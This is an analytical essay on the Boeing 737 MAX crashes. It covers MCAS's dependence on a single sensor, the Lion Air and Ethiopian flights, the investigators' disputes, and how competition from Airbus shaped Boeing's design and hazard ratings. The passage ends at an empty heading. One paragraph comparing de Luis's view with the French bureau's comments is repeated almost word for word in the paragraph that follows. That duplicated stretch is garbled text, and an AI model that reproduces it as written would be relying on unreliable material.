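# The Boeing 737 MAX as a case of competitive pressure weakening several safety barriers at once

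## What went wrong on the two flights?

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner that entered service in May 2017. It is the fourth generation of the 737, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967, and Boeing developed it to match the fuel efficiency of a rival, the Airbus A320neo. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed outside Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed a chain of faulty assumptions, management failures and weak oversight rather than one broken part. The case has become a common example of competition weakening several safeguards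 at once, and writers on artificial intelligence have applied it to the rivalry among AI developers.

### The sensor, the tail and the software

An aircraft's angle of attack (AOA) is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift grows with this angle up to a point, beyond which the airflow breaks away from the wing and the aircraft stalls. The 737 measures the angle with a small vane on each side of the nose, and its computers use the reading to warn of a stall and to correct the displayed airspeed and altitude. One bad vane therefore sets off several alarms at once. The "stick shaker" vibrates a pilot's control column to warn of a stall that is not happening, and messages appear that the two pilots' airspeeds and altitudes disagree. Another alert, which should have shown that the vanes disagreed, did not work on most MAX aircraft.

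Pilots raise and lower the nose with the control column, which moves hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. For lasting changes they "trim" by moving the whole horizontal stabilizer, the larger surface in front of the hinge. They do this with thumb switches that run an electric motor, or by hand with a wheel in the cockpit. Two cutout switches on the centre console cut power to the motor, leaving only the hand wheel. A scale shows the stabilizer's position from 0 (full nose-down) to 17 (full nose-up), with neutral at about 4. A stabilizer set far nose-down can overpower a pilot pulling on the column with full strength.

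The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that moved the stabilizer nose-down without a pilot's command. Boeing added it for rare manoeuvres close to a stall, and by the time the aircraft entered service it relied on a single vane. It worked only with the autopilot off and the wing flaps retracted. When the vane's reading was high, MCAS ran the motor for up to nine or ten seconds and moved the stabilizer by about 2.5 units. A pilot could interrupt it with the thumb switches. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS started again, with no limit on how many times it could do so.

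### The flight of 28 October

The Lion Air aircraft was about ten weeks old when the captain's airspeed and altitude began disappearing from his display. The repair history comes from the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of KNKT, Indonesia's transportation safety committee. Engineers in Manado reset circuit breakers but postponed a wiring check because it was raining and they feared lightning. On 28 October, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor. The old sensor was faulty, with an electrical coil that stopped working below about 60°C, but the replacement's readings were off by about 21 degrees. It had been removed from another 737 in 2017 and sent to a repair shop, Xtra Aerospace, which KNKT concluded had miscalibrated it.

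A test after installation should have caught this. Denpasar lacked the recommended test fixture, so the engineer used the permitted alternative, which was to push the vane to its top, middle and bottom positions and check the values on an onboard computer. The engineer did not record the values. The engineer later gave investigators photographs, but the clock in one showed a time before the new sensor had arrived, and others came from a different aircraft.

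That evening the aircraft flew to Jakarta as flight 043. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted and, according to Australian Aviation's *Indonesia releases preliminary report on Lion Air crash* (2018), stayed on for the whole flight. With the flaps up, MCAS began to push the nose down. Bloomberg reported in March 2019 that an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat recognised the problem and saved the aircraft by telling the crew to cut power to the stabilizer motor. The crew flew on using the hand wheel and landed at 22:56.

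Their entry in the maintenance log listed disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes and one warning light, but left out the stick shaker and the moving stabilizer. An engineer in Jakarta, working from that entry, flushed the air-pressure lines and cleaned a connector. Both repairs passed their tests, but neither involved the vane. The engineer released the aircraft at 02:30.

### Lion Air 610

A new crew took off at 06:20, and the stick shaker started at once. The first officer called out the airspeed and altitude disagreements and asked whether the captain meant to turn back, but got no reply. At 06:22:33 the flaps finished retracting and an automatic nose-down command ran for about ten seconds. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again, and MCAS stopped because it could not work with them extended. The crew could not have known why, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots'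 manuals. Less than three minutes later the flaps were retracted again, though the voice recorder captured no mention of it, and MCAS resumed.

MCAS activated 21 times over the next five minutes. The crew countered each activation with the thumb switches and held the aircraft near 5,000 feet. Meanwhile, the first officer spent more than a minute looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist and then read through it, but it addressed a symptom and not the movement of the stabilizer. Neither pilot used the cutout switches.

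At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's timeline of the cockpit recording does not include him explaining the trimming he had been doing. The first officer also pressed the thumb switches, but mostly for a second or two at a time. Four more MCAS activations moved the stabilizer from 5.4 units to 0.3 in under a minute. By then he was pulling on the control column with 93 pounds of force, and the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute. A fifth activation had just begun when the recording stopped.

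### Ethiopian 302

Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin after the Lion Air crash, and the second crew, unlike the first, knew that MCAS existed. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB), gives a second-by-second account of what they did with that knowledge.

Seconds after lift-off, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right vane showed about 15, and the stick shaker started. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot. On the third attempt it stayed on for 32 seconds, pitched the nose down to reach a false minimum speed, and disconnected. The engines stayed near take-off thrust throughout.

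MCAS activated four times between 05:40:00 and 05:43:21 (universal time), on a flight that lasted about six minutes from the start of the take-off roll:

- The first activation ran for nine seconds and left the stabilizer at 2.1 units. The captain was pulling with about 90 pounds of force, yet he trimmed back for only two seconds.
- He interrupted the second with nine seconds of nose-up trim. The first officer twice suggested the cutout switches, the captain agreed, and they cut the power with the stabilizer at 2.3 units, still well nose-down.
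- The third moved nothing, because the motor had no power.
- The fourth came after someone had restored the power. It moved the stabilizer to 1 unit, and the aircraft dived. The recording ended 23 seconds after it began.

Between the third activation and the fourth, the pilots spent more than two minutes pulling together on their control columns. The aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. The first officer tried the hand wheel and reported that it was not working, because at that speed the air load on the tail was too great for a pilot to turn it. The crew had taken the step that saved flight 043, but with the nose already down and the aircraft going too fast. They could either leave the electric motor off and be unable to move the stabilizer, or turn it back on, which would allow MCAS to use it again.

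### Who investigated

Six inquiries supply most of the evidence on the two crashes, and they had different jobs.

- KNKT ran the Lion Air investigation and published its final report in October 2019.
- EAIB ran the Ethiopian investigation and published in December 2022. The French bureau BEA read the flight recorders at its facilities near Paris, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part on behalf of the country that built the aircraft.
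- The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which the FAA convened, brought together experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities under Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman. It reported in October 2019 on how the FAA had certified the MAX's flight controls.
- The Transportation Department's Special Committee was a panel of outside experts whom the Transportation Secretary appointed to examine the FAA's certification process in general. It reported in January 2020.
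- The Transportation Department's Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, published a timeline in June 2020 of the certification and of the FAA's actions after the Lion Air crash.
- The House committee published its report in September 2020 after 18 months of work, which included five hearings, two dozen interviews and some 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote it.

The authorship of the House report is a reason to treat its wording with some care, such as its description of the FAA's oversight as "grossly insufficient". It is a weaker reason to doubt the company emails and interview transcripts that the report draws on, most of which no other inquiry made public.

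### The dispute over the crews and the repairs

Nobody involved in these inquiries denies that MCAS pushed both aircraft down. The argument is about how much else belongs in the explanation.

KNKT, which investigated the Lion Air crash, named nine contributing factors, including the miscalibrated sensor, the incomplete log entry and the crew's poor coordination. The first officer's training records included years of remarks about weak situational awareness, and in 2017 an examiner noted that he had the wrong idea of how to recover from a stall. KNKT's chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, told reporters that the crash might not have happened if any one of the nine factors had been absent, according to the Indonesian news agency Antara.

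EAIB, by contrast, gave one probable cause, MCAS acting on a false reading, and listed only contributing factors related to MCAS. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments when EAIB left them out of the final report. In *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, the French agency BEA accepted EAIB's account of MCAS but criticised it for not addressing the two minutes before MCAS first activated. When the stick shaker activates, pilots are supposed to follow a memorised drill in which they switch off the autopilot and the automatic throttle, but this captain kept trying to turn the autopilot on and never reduced thrust. BEA added that pilots in simulator sessions found it instinctive to keep trimming until they had relieved the load on the column. It also criticised the airline for distributing Boeing's bulletin through a document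 app with no means of checking that pilots had understood it. The first officer had 361 hours of total flying experience.

The two sides also disagreed about the vane. EAIB suspected poor production quality and pointed to electrical and flight-control faults that had begun 18 days after delivery. BEA replied that the sensor manufacturer's wind-tunnel tests and modelling left only one possible scenario, that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the vane. The manufacturer had an interest in that conclusion, but EAIB was not disinterested either, since it reports to the Ethiopian transport ministry and the state owns the airline. The NTSB also complained that the Ethiopian investigators never searched the ground under the flight path for bird remains. A bird strike seems the more likely explanation.

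Javier de Luis, an MIT aerospace professor whose sister died on flight 302, objected to the whole emphasis. In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), a reprinted Seattle Times article, he argued that no aircraft should crash because one sensor fails, and that procedures this complicated guarantee that a crew will get something wrong. I doubt that his view and the French comments really conflict. Boeing's design relied on pilots to recognise a false MCAS activation quickly and use the cutout switches, so any finding that a crew reacted badly is also a finding about that reliance. Of the three crews that met the fault, one landed, reportedly with a third pilot's help.

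The French comments and his conflict less than they seem to. Boeing's design relied on pilots to recognise a false MCAS activation quickly and use the cutout switches, so every finding that a crew reacted badly also bears on that design choice. Of the three crews that faced the fault, one landed, reportedly with help from a third pilot.

### Four barriers

A safety barrier is a safeguard meant to stop a fault from becoming a disaster even when other safeguards have failed. Airline maintenance is one, and it failed before Lion Air 610. It cannot explain both crashes, though, if a repair shop spoiled one vane and a bird broke the other. Four barriers, all of which Boeing and the FAA had a hand in, bear on the two crashes together:

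- the design and its hazard analysis, in which engineers work out what each failure could do and build in protection against it
- informed and trained pilots, who know what a system does and have practised the response
- independent certification, in which people who do not answer to the manufacturer's managers check the design
- the response to a first accident, in which the manufacturer and the regulator find the fault and remove it, or stop the flying, before it kills again

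Schedule pressure does not belong on the list of barriers because it acts on them, and relaxing it would not by itself have stopped a false sensor reading from moving the tail. A deadline can shorten a hazard analysis or rush an approval, and a barrier built with enough margin can still hold. But one deadline can weaken several barriers in the same months, and four safeguards then protect passengers less well than four independent ones would.

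## Why did Boeing re-engine the 737 instead of replacing it?

The deadline on the MAX came from Boeing's decision in the summer of 2011 to re-engine the 737, which meant keeping the existing airframe and fitting newer engines. Boeing had argued against re-engining for most of a year. Its managers preferred a "clean-sheet" design, an entirely new aircraft, which they expected to replace the 737 Next Generation (737 NG), the model that airlines were then buying, around the end of the decade.

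### From refusal to launch

In late 2010, Boeing executives publicly argued against putting new engines on the 737 (statements collected in Franck, Lewis and Udis, *Global Aerospace Industries*, 2012). In September the chief financial officer, James Bell, said that a new engine would bring only a single-digit improvement after allowing for the cost and weight of the redesign. In November Nicole Piasecki, a vice president, said that different engines on the same model would complicate airlines' fleets, and that she could think of virtually no customer pushing for them.

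On 1 December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, short for "new engine option", and promised that it would burn up to 15% less fuel than the standard A320. The saving came from new engines and upturned wingtips, and Airbus left the rest of the airframe nearly unchanged. According to *Airbus in $1.3 billion revamp to boost A320 sales* (Hepher, 2010), Airbus expected to spend just over €1 billion, start deliveries in spring 2016 and wait until about 2025 before developing an all-new aircraft. Airbus was also under pressure from manufacturers in Canada, China and Russia that were trying to enter the same market.

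Larcker and Tayan, in *Boeing 737 MAX*, put fuel at 15 to 20% of an airline's spending, so a 15% fuel saving would cut its total costs by 2 or 3%. That matters a great deal because many passengers switch airlines over small differences in fare.

In early 2011 Boeing was still reluctant to re-engine the 737. On 14 January James Albaugh, who ran its commercial aircraft division, told employees that it was very hard to find a compelling business case for doing so, though Boeing had made no firm decision. He added that Airbus would find re-engining harder than it expected and that customers did not see the sense in a re-engined aircraft. In February Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney, said that the company's "current bias" was towards an all-new aircraft, according to the aviation news site The Air Current (2019).

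American Airlines had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. *Race that set Boeing on crash course*, a New York Times investigation (Gelles, Kitroeff and colleagues, 2019), reports that American's chief executive, Gerard Arpey, called McNerney that spring to say that a deal with Airbus for hundreds of aircraft was close, and that Boeing would have to move aggressively if it wanted the business. It also reports that people at American had at first doubted that Boeing took the threat seriously. Airbus kept a sales team in a hotel suite near the airline's headquarters, while Boeing visited less often. In June Airbus took orders for 730 aircraft at the Paris Air Show, most of them for the neo.

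On 20 July, American announced an order for 460 aircraft, 260 from Airbus (130 of them neos) and 200 from Boeing. Boeing had lost its exclusive hold on American even though it had given up its plan for a new aircraft. Half of Boeing's share was 737 NGs, and the other half was a re-engined 737 that did not yet have a name or a settled design. At the press conference, Albaugh said that Boeing still had to complete the configuration over the following weeks and get its board's approval, FlightGlobal reported.

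The board approved the 737 MAX on 30 August. Boeing (2011) announced commitments for 496 aircraft from five airlines, with deliveries to begin in 2017, and claimed that the MAX would burn 4% less fuel than the neo. Airbus's sales chief, John Leahy, replied that the MAX could not possibly match the neo's efficiency, according to *737*, The Herald's launch-day report. By then the neo had more than 1,200 orders.

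### What each aircraft would have cost

In 2011 Richard Aboulafia, an analyst at the consultancy Teal Group, estimated that developing a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and re-engining the 737 about $3 billion. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure relied on these figures. The Air Current put the cost of a new design at $15 billion. These estimates came from outside Boeing, but by either one a new aircraft would have cost several times as much as re-engining the 737.

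The time saved is harder to estimate. A former senior Boeing official told Gelles and colleagues that the MAX would be far quicker, easier and cheaper than starting from scratch, and would save airlines almost as much fuel. Gelles and colleagues give a decade for a new aircraft and six years for the MAX. Larcker and Tayan give five to nine years for a new aircraft and three to five for a modified one. The MAX reached its first customer less than six years after launch, about when Boeing had promised, but that is within Larcker and Tayan's range for a new aircraft. Re-engining may therefore have saved less time than the usual comparison suggests, unless a new aircraft would have run late.

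Boeing's latest clean-sheet aircraft, the 787 Dreamliner, was about three years behind schedule and had not reached any customers when American Airlines placed its order. Steven Udvar-Hazy, who ran the aircraft leasing company Air Lease and had bought jets from Boeing and Airbus for decades, called the re-engined 737 a "Band-aid" and blamed the money that Boeing was losing on the 787 and the 747-8, according to The Herald's *Udvar-Hazy*. By January 2015, Boeing's losses on building 787s had passed $26 billion, on top of its development spending. The 737, which Piasecki called the company's "bread and butter", helped to cover these costs, and a failed replacement would have put that income at risk.

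Albaugh gave a different reason on the day of the American order. He said the technology for a new aircraft existed, but Boeing did not know how to build 40, 50 or 60 composite aircraft a month. The 737 plant was then building 35 aluminium aircraft a month. Boeing had just reversed itself under pressure from Airbus and had reason to prefer an explanation about factories, so this one deserves some suspicion, but the 787's troubles make it believable. In the fuller quotation in AIN's *Boeing Takes Minimalist Approach to 737 MAX* (2011), Albaugh added that the longer Boeing took to find the answer, the more its customers worried about getting an efficient aircraft "now rather than later". Doubts about production meant a new aircraft would take longer, and the neo made that delay a commercial problem. Without the neo, Boeing could have spent a few more years on the factory problem while it kept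 selling the 737 NG.

### Date, cost and sameness

Competitive pressure is the incentive to cut cost, time or friction because a rival may otherwise take customers or the lead. It produced three constraints on the MAX, which did not all have the same source.

Competition from Airbus made an early delivery date important. Airlines always want lower fuel bills sooner, but in 2010 they had nowhere else to get them. Once Airbus was taking orders for delivery in 2016 or earlier, Boeing's customers could buy a more efficient aircraft from Airbus instead of waiting for Boeing's. Even the MAX was due up to two years after the neo, and a new aircraft at the end of the decade would have been further behind. Airlines that switch manufacturer tend not to switch back for a long time, since they keep aircraft for decades.

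Boeing also needed to keep development costs low, partly because of Airbus. The neo cost Airbus only about €1 billion to develop, so a new Boeing aircraft that cost $10 billion or more would have had to compete on price with one that had far less to recover. Boeing's spending on the 787 had left less money for other projects, and critics also point to the company's increased focus on shareholders after its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. Boeing would probably have had a tight budget for a 737 replacement even if Airbus had done nothing, so cost is the weakest of the three reasons as evidence for the effect of competition.

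Boeing's customers wanted the new model to be similar to the 737 NG. An airline with hundreds of 737s has pilots, mechanics and spare parts for 737s, and it saves money if the next model uses all of them. Piasecki's remark about fleet complexity shows that Boeing knew this before the neo existed. Southwest Airlines, the biggest example, even wrote a penalty into its contract if the new model required simulator training. Rick Ludtke, an engineer who helped design the MAX cockpit, told Gelles and colleagues that the company had a ground rule of limiting changes in the hope of avoiding that training. His team wanted to lay out the new digital displays so that pilots could read them more easily, but a new layout might have required training, so they drew the old gauges on the screen instead.

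Airlines wanted the new plane to be similar to the existing 737, and the A320neo made it riskier for Boeing to refuse them. The neo offered A320 operators the same continuity, so a 737 airline that had to retrain its pilots for a new Boeing might as well have considered switching to Airbus. The Air Current made this point about a clean-sheet design, which it said risked "unlocking" operators who had counted on one generation of 737 following another.

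Keeping the MAX similar to the 737 NG also helped with the other two constraints, cost and schedule. If the two aircraft were close enough, the FAA could approve the MAX through an amended type certificate, which covers a changed version of an approved design. This was quicker and cheaper than certifying a new aircraft. A manager who argued for a change that made the MAX too different was therefore also arguing for higher costs and a delay.

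### The case for re-engining

The best argument for re-engining the 737 predates the launch of the MAX. Aboulafia (2010), in *November 2010 Letter*, thought that Boeing could rely on discounted 737 NGs for a few years and then replace them. By the following summer he had changed his mind. Aboulafia (2011), in *July 2011 Letter*, argued that engines supply most of the improvement from one generation of airliner to the next, and that the new airframe technologies Boeing's supporters talked about would not be ready that decade. If Boeing waited, every large order would be a contest between one bidder with new engines and one without. He wrote that Boeing should offer a re-engined 737 "fast", provided that it was technically feasible. Hindsight makes the MAX look like a shortcut, and Sash Tusa, an equity analyst, said in 2019 that Boeing had launched it "in a panic", according to Gulf Times'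 *Boeing 737 crashes raise tough questions on aircraft automation*.

He had some evidence. Bombardier's CSeries, an all-new aircraft with the same generation of engines as the neo, won 30 firm orders at the Paris Air Show, while total commitments for the neo passed 1,000. Republic, the CSeries' biggest customer, ordered 40 of the smaller neos at the same show. The comparison is rough, since Bombardier was a newcomer without Airbus's financing or existing fleet, but it suggests that airlines in 2011 would not pay much extra for a new airframe.

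After the crashes, Aboulafia still argued that there had been "no business case for a clean-sheet design", as Quartz's *A complete guide to Boeing’s current crisis* reported. Samuel Engel, a consultant at ICF, told Quartz that new engines had driven almost every stage of jet development. Aboulafia also supplied the $10 billion and $3 billion estimates, so a good deal of the argument rests on one analyst. But Airbus, which had no 787 to pay for, had reached the same conclusion about its own aircraft, and its decision is harder to attribute to Boeing's finances or culture.

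The argument for a new aircraft is mostly about strategy. Cranky Flier's *If Boeing Had Taken a Different Path*, a July 2019 blog post, argued that a new aircraft could have covered routes that the stretched 737 cannot, and would have left Boeing better placed in the long run. The post concedes that this would have given Airbus a lead of several years and that the judgement benefits from hindsight. Orders do not show clearly which choice was better. Boeing had sold more than 3,600 MAXs by the time the FAA certified it in March 2017, making it the company's fastest-selling aircraft. But Airbus' *First A320neo delivery opens new era in commercial aviation* (2016) claimed about 60% of the market for the neo, so the MAX limited Boeing's losses to Airbus without reversing them.

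On balance, the choice to re-engine looks reasonable. Boeing could have re-engined the 737 without committing in advance to a training requirement.

The comparison with Airbus also flatters Boeing, because the 737 was harder to re-engine than the A320. Its design is two decades older, and it sits much closer to the ground. More efficient engines need bigger fans. The fan on the 737 NG measured 61.8 inches across, and in 2011 Boeing was planning one of 66 or 68 inches for the MAX, against 78 or 81 for the neo. Boeing told AIN that the 737 was no harder to re-engine, but there was not enough room under the wing even for the MAX's smaller fan. Longer main landing gear would have made room, but Larcker and Tayan explain that Boeing would then have had to redesign the wings, where the gear is attached, and the fuselage, into which it folds. That would have cost more and required new pilot training.

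Boeing lengthened only the nose gear, by about eight inches, and mounted the engines further forward and higher. In January, Albaugh had warned his staff that new engines on the A320 would "ripple through the airplane". On the MAX, the new engine position made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, so Boeing added MCAS to counter this tendency.

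## How did MCAS come to depend on one sensor?

### What the larger engines did to the controls

The casing around a jet engine, called a nacelle, produces little lift in level flight. When the nose rises, air strikes the nacelle from below and it begins to act like a short wing. The MAX's nacelles are wider than those of the 737 NG and sit further forward, so their lift acts further ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity and pushes the nose up. This increases the AOA, which makes the nacelles produce still more lift. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing found the effect during preliminary design, at high AOA and at middling speeds relative to the speed of sound. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure attributes the effect to engine thrust instead, but thrust from engines below the wings raises the nose of any 737,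 so nacelle lift better explains what changed on the MAX.

To certify the MAX, Boeing had to show that it handled acceptably in a wind-up turn, in which the pilot banks the aircraft at high speed and keeps tightening the turn. The force on the control column has to change smoothly as the AOA grows, because pilots judge partly by feel how close they are to the limit and can easily pull too far if the column slackens. The MAX's column did slacken. Boeing first tried vortex generators, small metal vanes that stir the airflow over the wing, but they did not fix the problem. It then added MCAS, software that tilted the stabilizer nose-down as the AOA rose, so the pilot had to keep pulling harder.

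Critics have disputed whether MCAS only corrected this feel or kept an unsafe aircraft from stalling. Greg Travis, a software engineer and private pilot whom the House committee quotes, argued that Boeing had built an unstable airframe and masked it with software. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found little to support this at high speed. The review's members noted nothing unsafe when they tried wind-up turns in Boeing's simulator with MCAS off. Boeing also flew such turns without the speed trim system, the older automatic function that MCAS extended, and found no unsafe behaviour up to about twice the force of gravity.

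The evidence at low speed is less favorable to Boeing. A stalling airliner has to make the stall obvious to the pilot, for instance by dropping its nose in a way the pilot cannot easily stop. The MAX's nose did drop in Boeing's flight tests, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that MCAS was probably causing this by moving the stabilizer, and could not rule out that the software worked as stall protection. That would have mattered in certification because FAA guidance does not accept a system for identifying stalls that a single failure can trigger by accident, and a single faulty vane could trigger MCAS.

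### The redesign of March 2016

Boeing had already built a system called MCAS for the KC-46, an Air Force refuelling tanker derived from the 767 airliner. The tanker's version read at least two vanes. It moved the stabilizer only once per activation, by a small amount, and the pilot could stop it by pulling back on the column.

The first version of MCAS on the MAX was also fairly mild. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and it activated only when both the angle of attack (AOA) and the g-force, the load that presses people into their seats in a tight turn, were high. Whether or not Boeing intended it, the g-force requirement also protected against a faulty AOA vane. If a vane had wrongly reported a high angle during an ordinary climb, MCAS would have stayed off because the g-force was too low.

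Early in 2016, test pilots found that the MAX handled badly as it neared a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March engineers proposed a wider role for MCAS, and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, approved it. An aircraft can stall in straight flight without any extra g-force, so MCAS could no longer wait for the g-force trigger. It also had to move the stabilizer further, because slower air pushes less strongly on the tail. In Boeing's coordination sheets, the internal documents that set out the requirements for MCAS, the maximum movement rose from 0.6 degrees in July 2015 to 2.5 degrees in March 2016. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, described this in a covering letter as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

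The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to the total, and each activation started from the stabilizer's current position. If a pilot undid only part of each movement, the stabilizer therefore ended up further nose-down every time. Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), a post on a specialist blog, argued that repetition gave a malfunctioning MCAS unlimited authority over the stabilizer. Tests by the Lion Air investigators in a MAX simulator support this. The column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter.

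Boeing's coordination sheets also required that MCAS not interfere with recovery from a dive. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told Congress in October 2019 that when the crews did not trim out MCAS, as Boeing had assumed they would, it put the aircraft into dives from which they could not recover.

### How the hazard rating permitted one vane

MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack (AOA) vanes at a time, switching sides from flight to flight. The arrangement came from the speed trim system, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review describes as single-channel, meaning it had no second source to check against. The vanes were known to be fragile. The House committee cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment, birds or other objects damaged AOA vanes on US aircraft.

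Whether a system needs a backup depends on how badly things could go without one. For each possible failure, the manufacturer works out the consequences and picks one of four ratings:

- "Minor" failures have slight effects, and the manufacturer need not calculate their odds.
- "Major" failures may reduce control or redundancy, or add to the crew's work. They must be remote.
- "Hazardous" failures are worse, and their probability must be no more than about one in 10 million.
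- "Catastrophic" failures would be expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. FAA guidance is that no single component failure should be able to cause one.

Boeing rated a false MCAS activation "major" within the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres in routine flying. Boeing reasoned that the pilot could counter the failure with the column alone and relieve the load with the trim switches, so the cutout switches were available but not necessary. This reasoning appears on a Boeing slide that an aviation forum user transcribed under the heading *From Boeing presentation to Congressional Hearing page 16 of 45*. Because of the "major" rating, Boeing did not have to give MCAS a second vane.

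In the wider operational envelope, which an aircraft enters only rarely, Boeing rated the same failure "hazardous" and had to meet the target of one in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that it did so partly by counting how seldom the aircraft would be there. Boeing put that chance at one in 1,000 and multiplied it by the chance of the system failing:

P(system fails) × P(aircraft in the outer envelope) = 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

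A system that failed as often as once in 10,000 could therefore pass. The reviewers objected that this was not standard practice, and that the figure of one in 1,000 is meant to help choose flight tests. This approach also did not protect a crew in a normal climb, where the rating was only "major".

Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as "minor", so software that shut MCAS down whenever the two vanes disagreed would have turned a major failure into a minor one. The reviewers questioned the "minor" rating because the MAX needed MCAS to meet the handling rules. Still, Boeing chose this remedy after the crashes. In October 2019 it said that MCAS would turn on only if both vanes agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never move the stabilizer further than a pilot could override with the column. The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), on the aircraft's return to service,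 lists the single vane and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues.

### Four seconds or ten

The "major" rating depended on Boeing's assumptions about pilots. Boeing assumed that they would notice the stabilizer moving, trim against it immediately and, if it kept moving, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Boeing tested these assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate the failed vane that would cause the movement. The NTSB pointed out that the test pilots therefore faced no stick shaker and no warnings that airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. Boeing's engineering simulator also did not reproduce the force needed to turn the hand wheel, which the Ethiopian first officer could not turn.

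Boeing allowed four seconds for the pilot's response. The figure comes from FAA guidance for test flights, in which a test pilot who knows a fault is coming allows one second to recognise it and then waits three more before acting. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers had come to assume the same timing for ordinary crews, but it could find no studies to support the figure. The three-second delay dates back at least to guidance from 1968, when pilots watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the problem.

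The redesign made the assumption about pilots' reaction time matter much more. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, or a little over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. At that rate the first version would have reached its limit of 0.6 degrees in little more than two seconds, so a pilot who took longer than that to react would have had no more movement to undo. The new version kept going for about nine seconds, and a pilot who took that long to react would have had more than twice as much movement to undo as one who reacted in four.

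Boeing had evidence from the beginning of the programme that pilots might need more than four seconds to react. On 1 November 2012 an engineer emailed two test pilots about simulator sessions in which the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn. One pilot, with good teamwork in the cockpit, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches and found the result "catastrophic", because by then the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast.

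The fault in that test was a runaway that continued until the pilot stopped it, whereas the two accident crews faced repeated bursts. The test did not predict the crashes, but it showed that a professional test pilot in a simulator could take more than twice as long to respond as Boeing assumed airline crews would.

In the email, the engineer asked whether pilots with training and knowledge of MCAS would respond quickly enough to justify a "hazardous" rating, or whether Boeing should "step up to catastrophic" because some would not. A catastrophic rating would have made relying on a single vane very hard to defend. Boeing kept the "hazardous" rating, citing pilot training and teamwork in its coordination sheets. It later left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so airline pilots lacked the knowledge of MCAS that the engineer's question had assumed.

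The ten-second result appears in six versions of the coordination sheet between July 2015 and June 2018. Boeing could not show that it had sent any of them to the FAA. Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told House committee staff that they had not known of the result during the programme.

Boeing revisited the ratings after the March 2016 redesign. The NTSB reports that pilots tried the new version in a motion simulator and that Boeing concluded the classification did not need to change.

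### What engineers asked in 2015 and 2016

On 17 December 2015, three months before the redesign, a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" or whether the software did some checking. The engineer was an authorized representative, a Boeing employee permitted to act for the FAA in approving designs. Boeing kept MCAS dependent on a single vane.

The same engineer raised another concern after the redesigned MCAS began flying. On 13 June 2016, a test pilot in a low-speed manoeuvre found that MCAS was undoing his attempts to trim. The engineer saw in the flight data that the "ratchiness" of MCAS was making the aircraft oscillate, and recommended that Boeing log and examine the problem. Emails from the following week, which the House committee obtained, show how Boeing's staff dealt with it.

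On 15 June an engineer asked what would happen if the AOA or speed data were faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately". This may have been true if a vane stopped sending a signal, but MCAS could not detect a vane that sent a wrong one. The next day another engineer asked whether the trimming problem was a safety issue or only a certification issue. The colleague replied on 20 June that they did not think it was a safety issue, except that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabilizer far from where it should be. This is roughly what happened in the last minutes of Lion Air 610.

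At a review meeting on 22 June, the participants responded to the test pilot's complaint by agreeing to raise the AOA at which MCAS would start, an "easy fix" according to the minutes. As for faulty data, they concluded that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also be reacting to the failure and that MCAS was small in comparison, so it did not need to be redesigned. They also decided against further flight tests.

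The stick shaker and other alarms made MCAS harder to recognise, but the participants had treated them as a reason to worry less about it. Boeing had assumed that crews would start the runaway stabilizer procedure when the stabilizer first moved. The NTSB found that the combination of alerts did not prompt them to do so on any of the three flights with a faulty vane.

In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, Boeing told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated false activations during development and had judged them no worse than a single one. This is correct only if the pilot fully reverses each activation before the next begins, as the Lion Air captain more or less did for several minutes. Boeing had recorded its reasons only in an email summarising the June 2016 meeting, not in its formal certification records. It told the House committee that the group had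 relied on its collective expertise and on crews' use of well-understood piloting techniques.

### Commercial goals and engineering error

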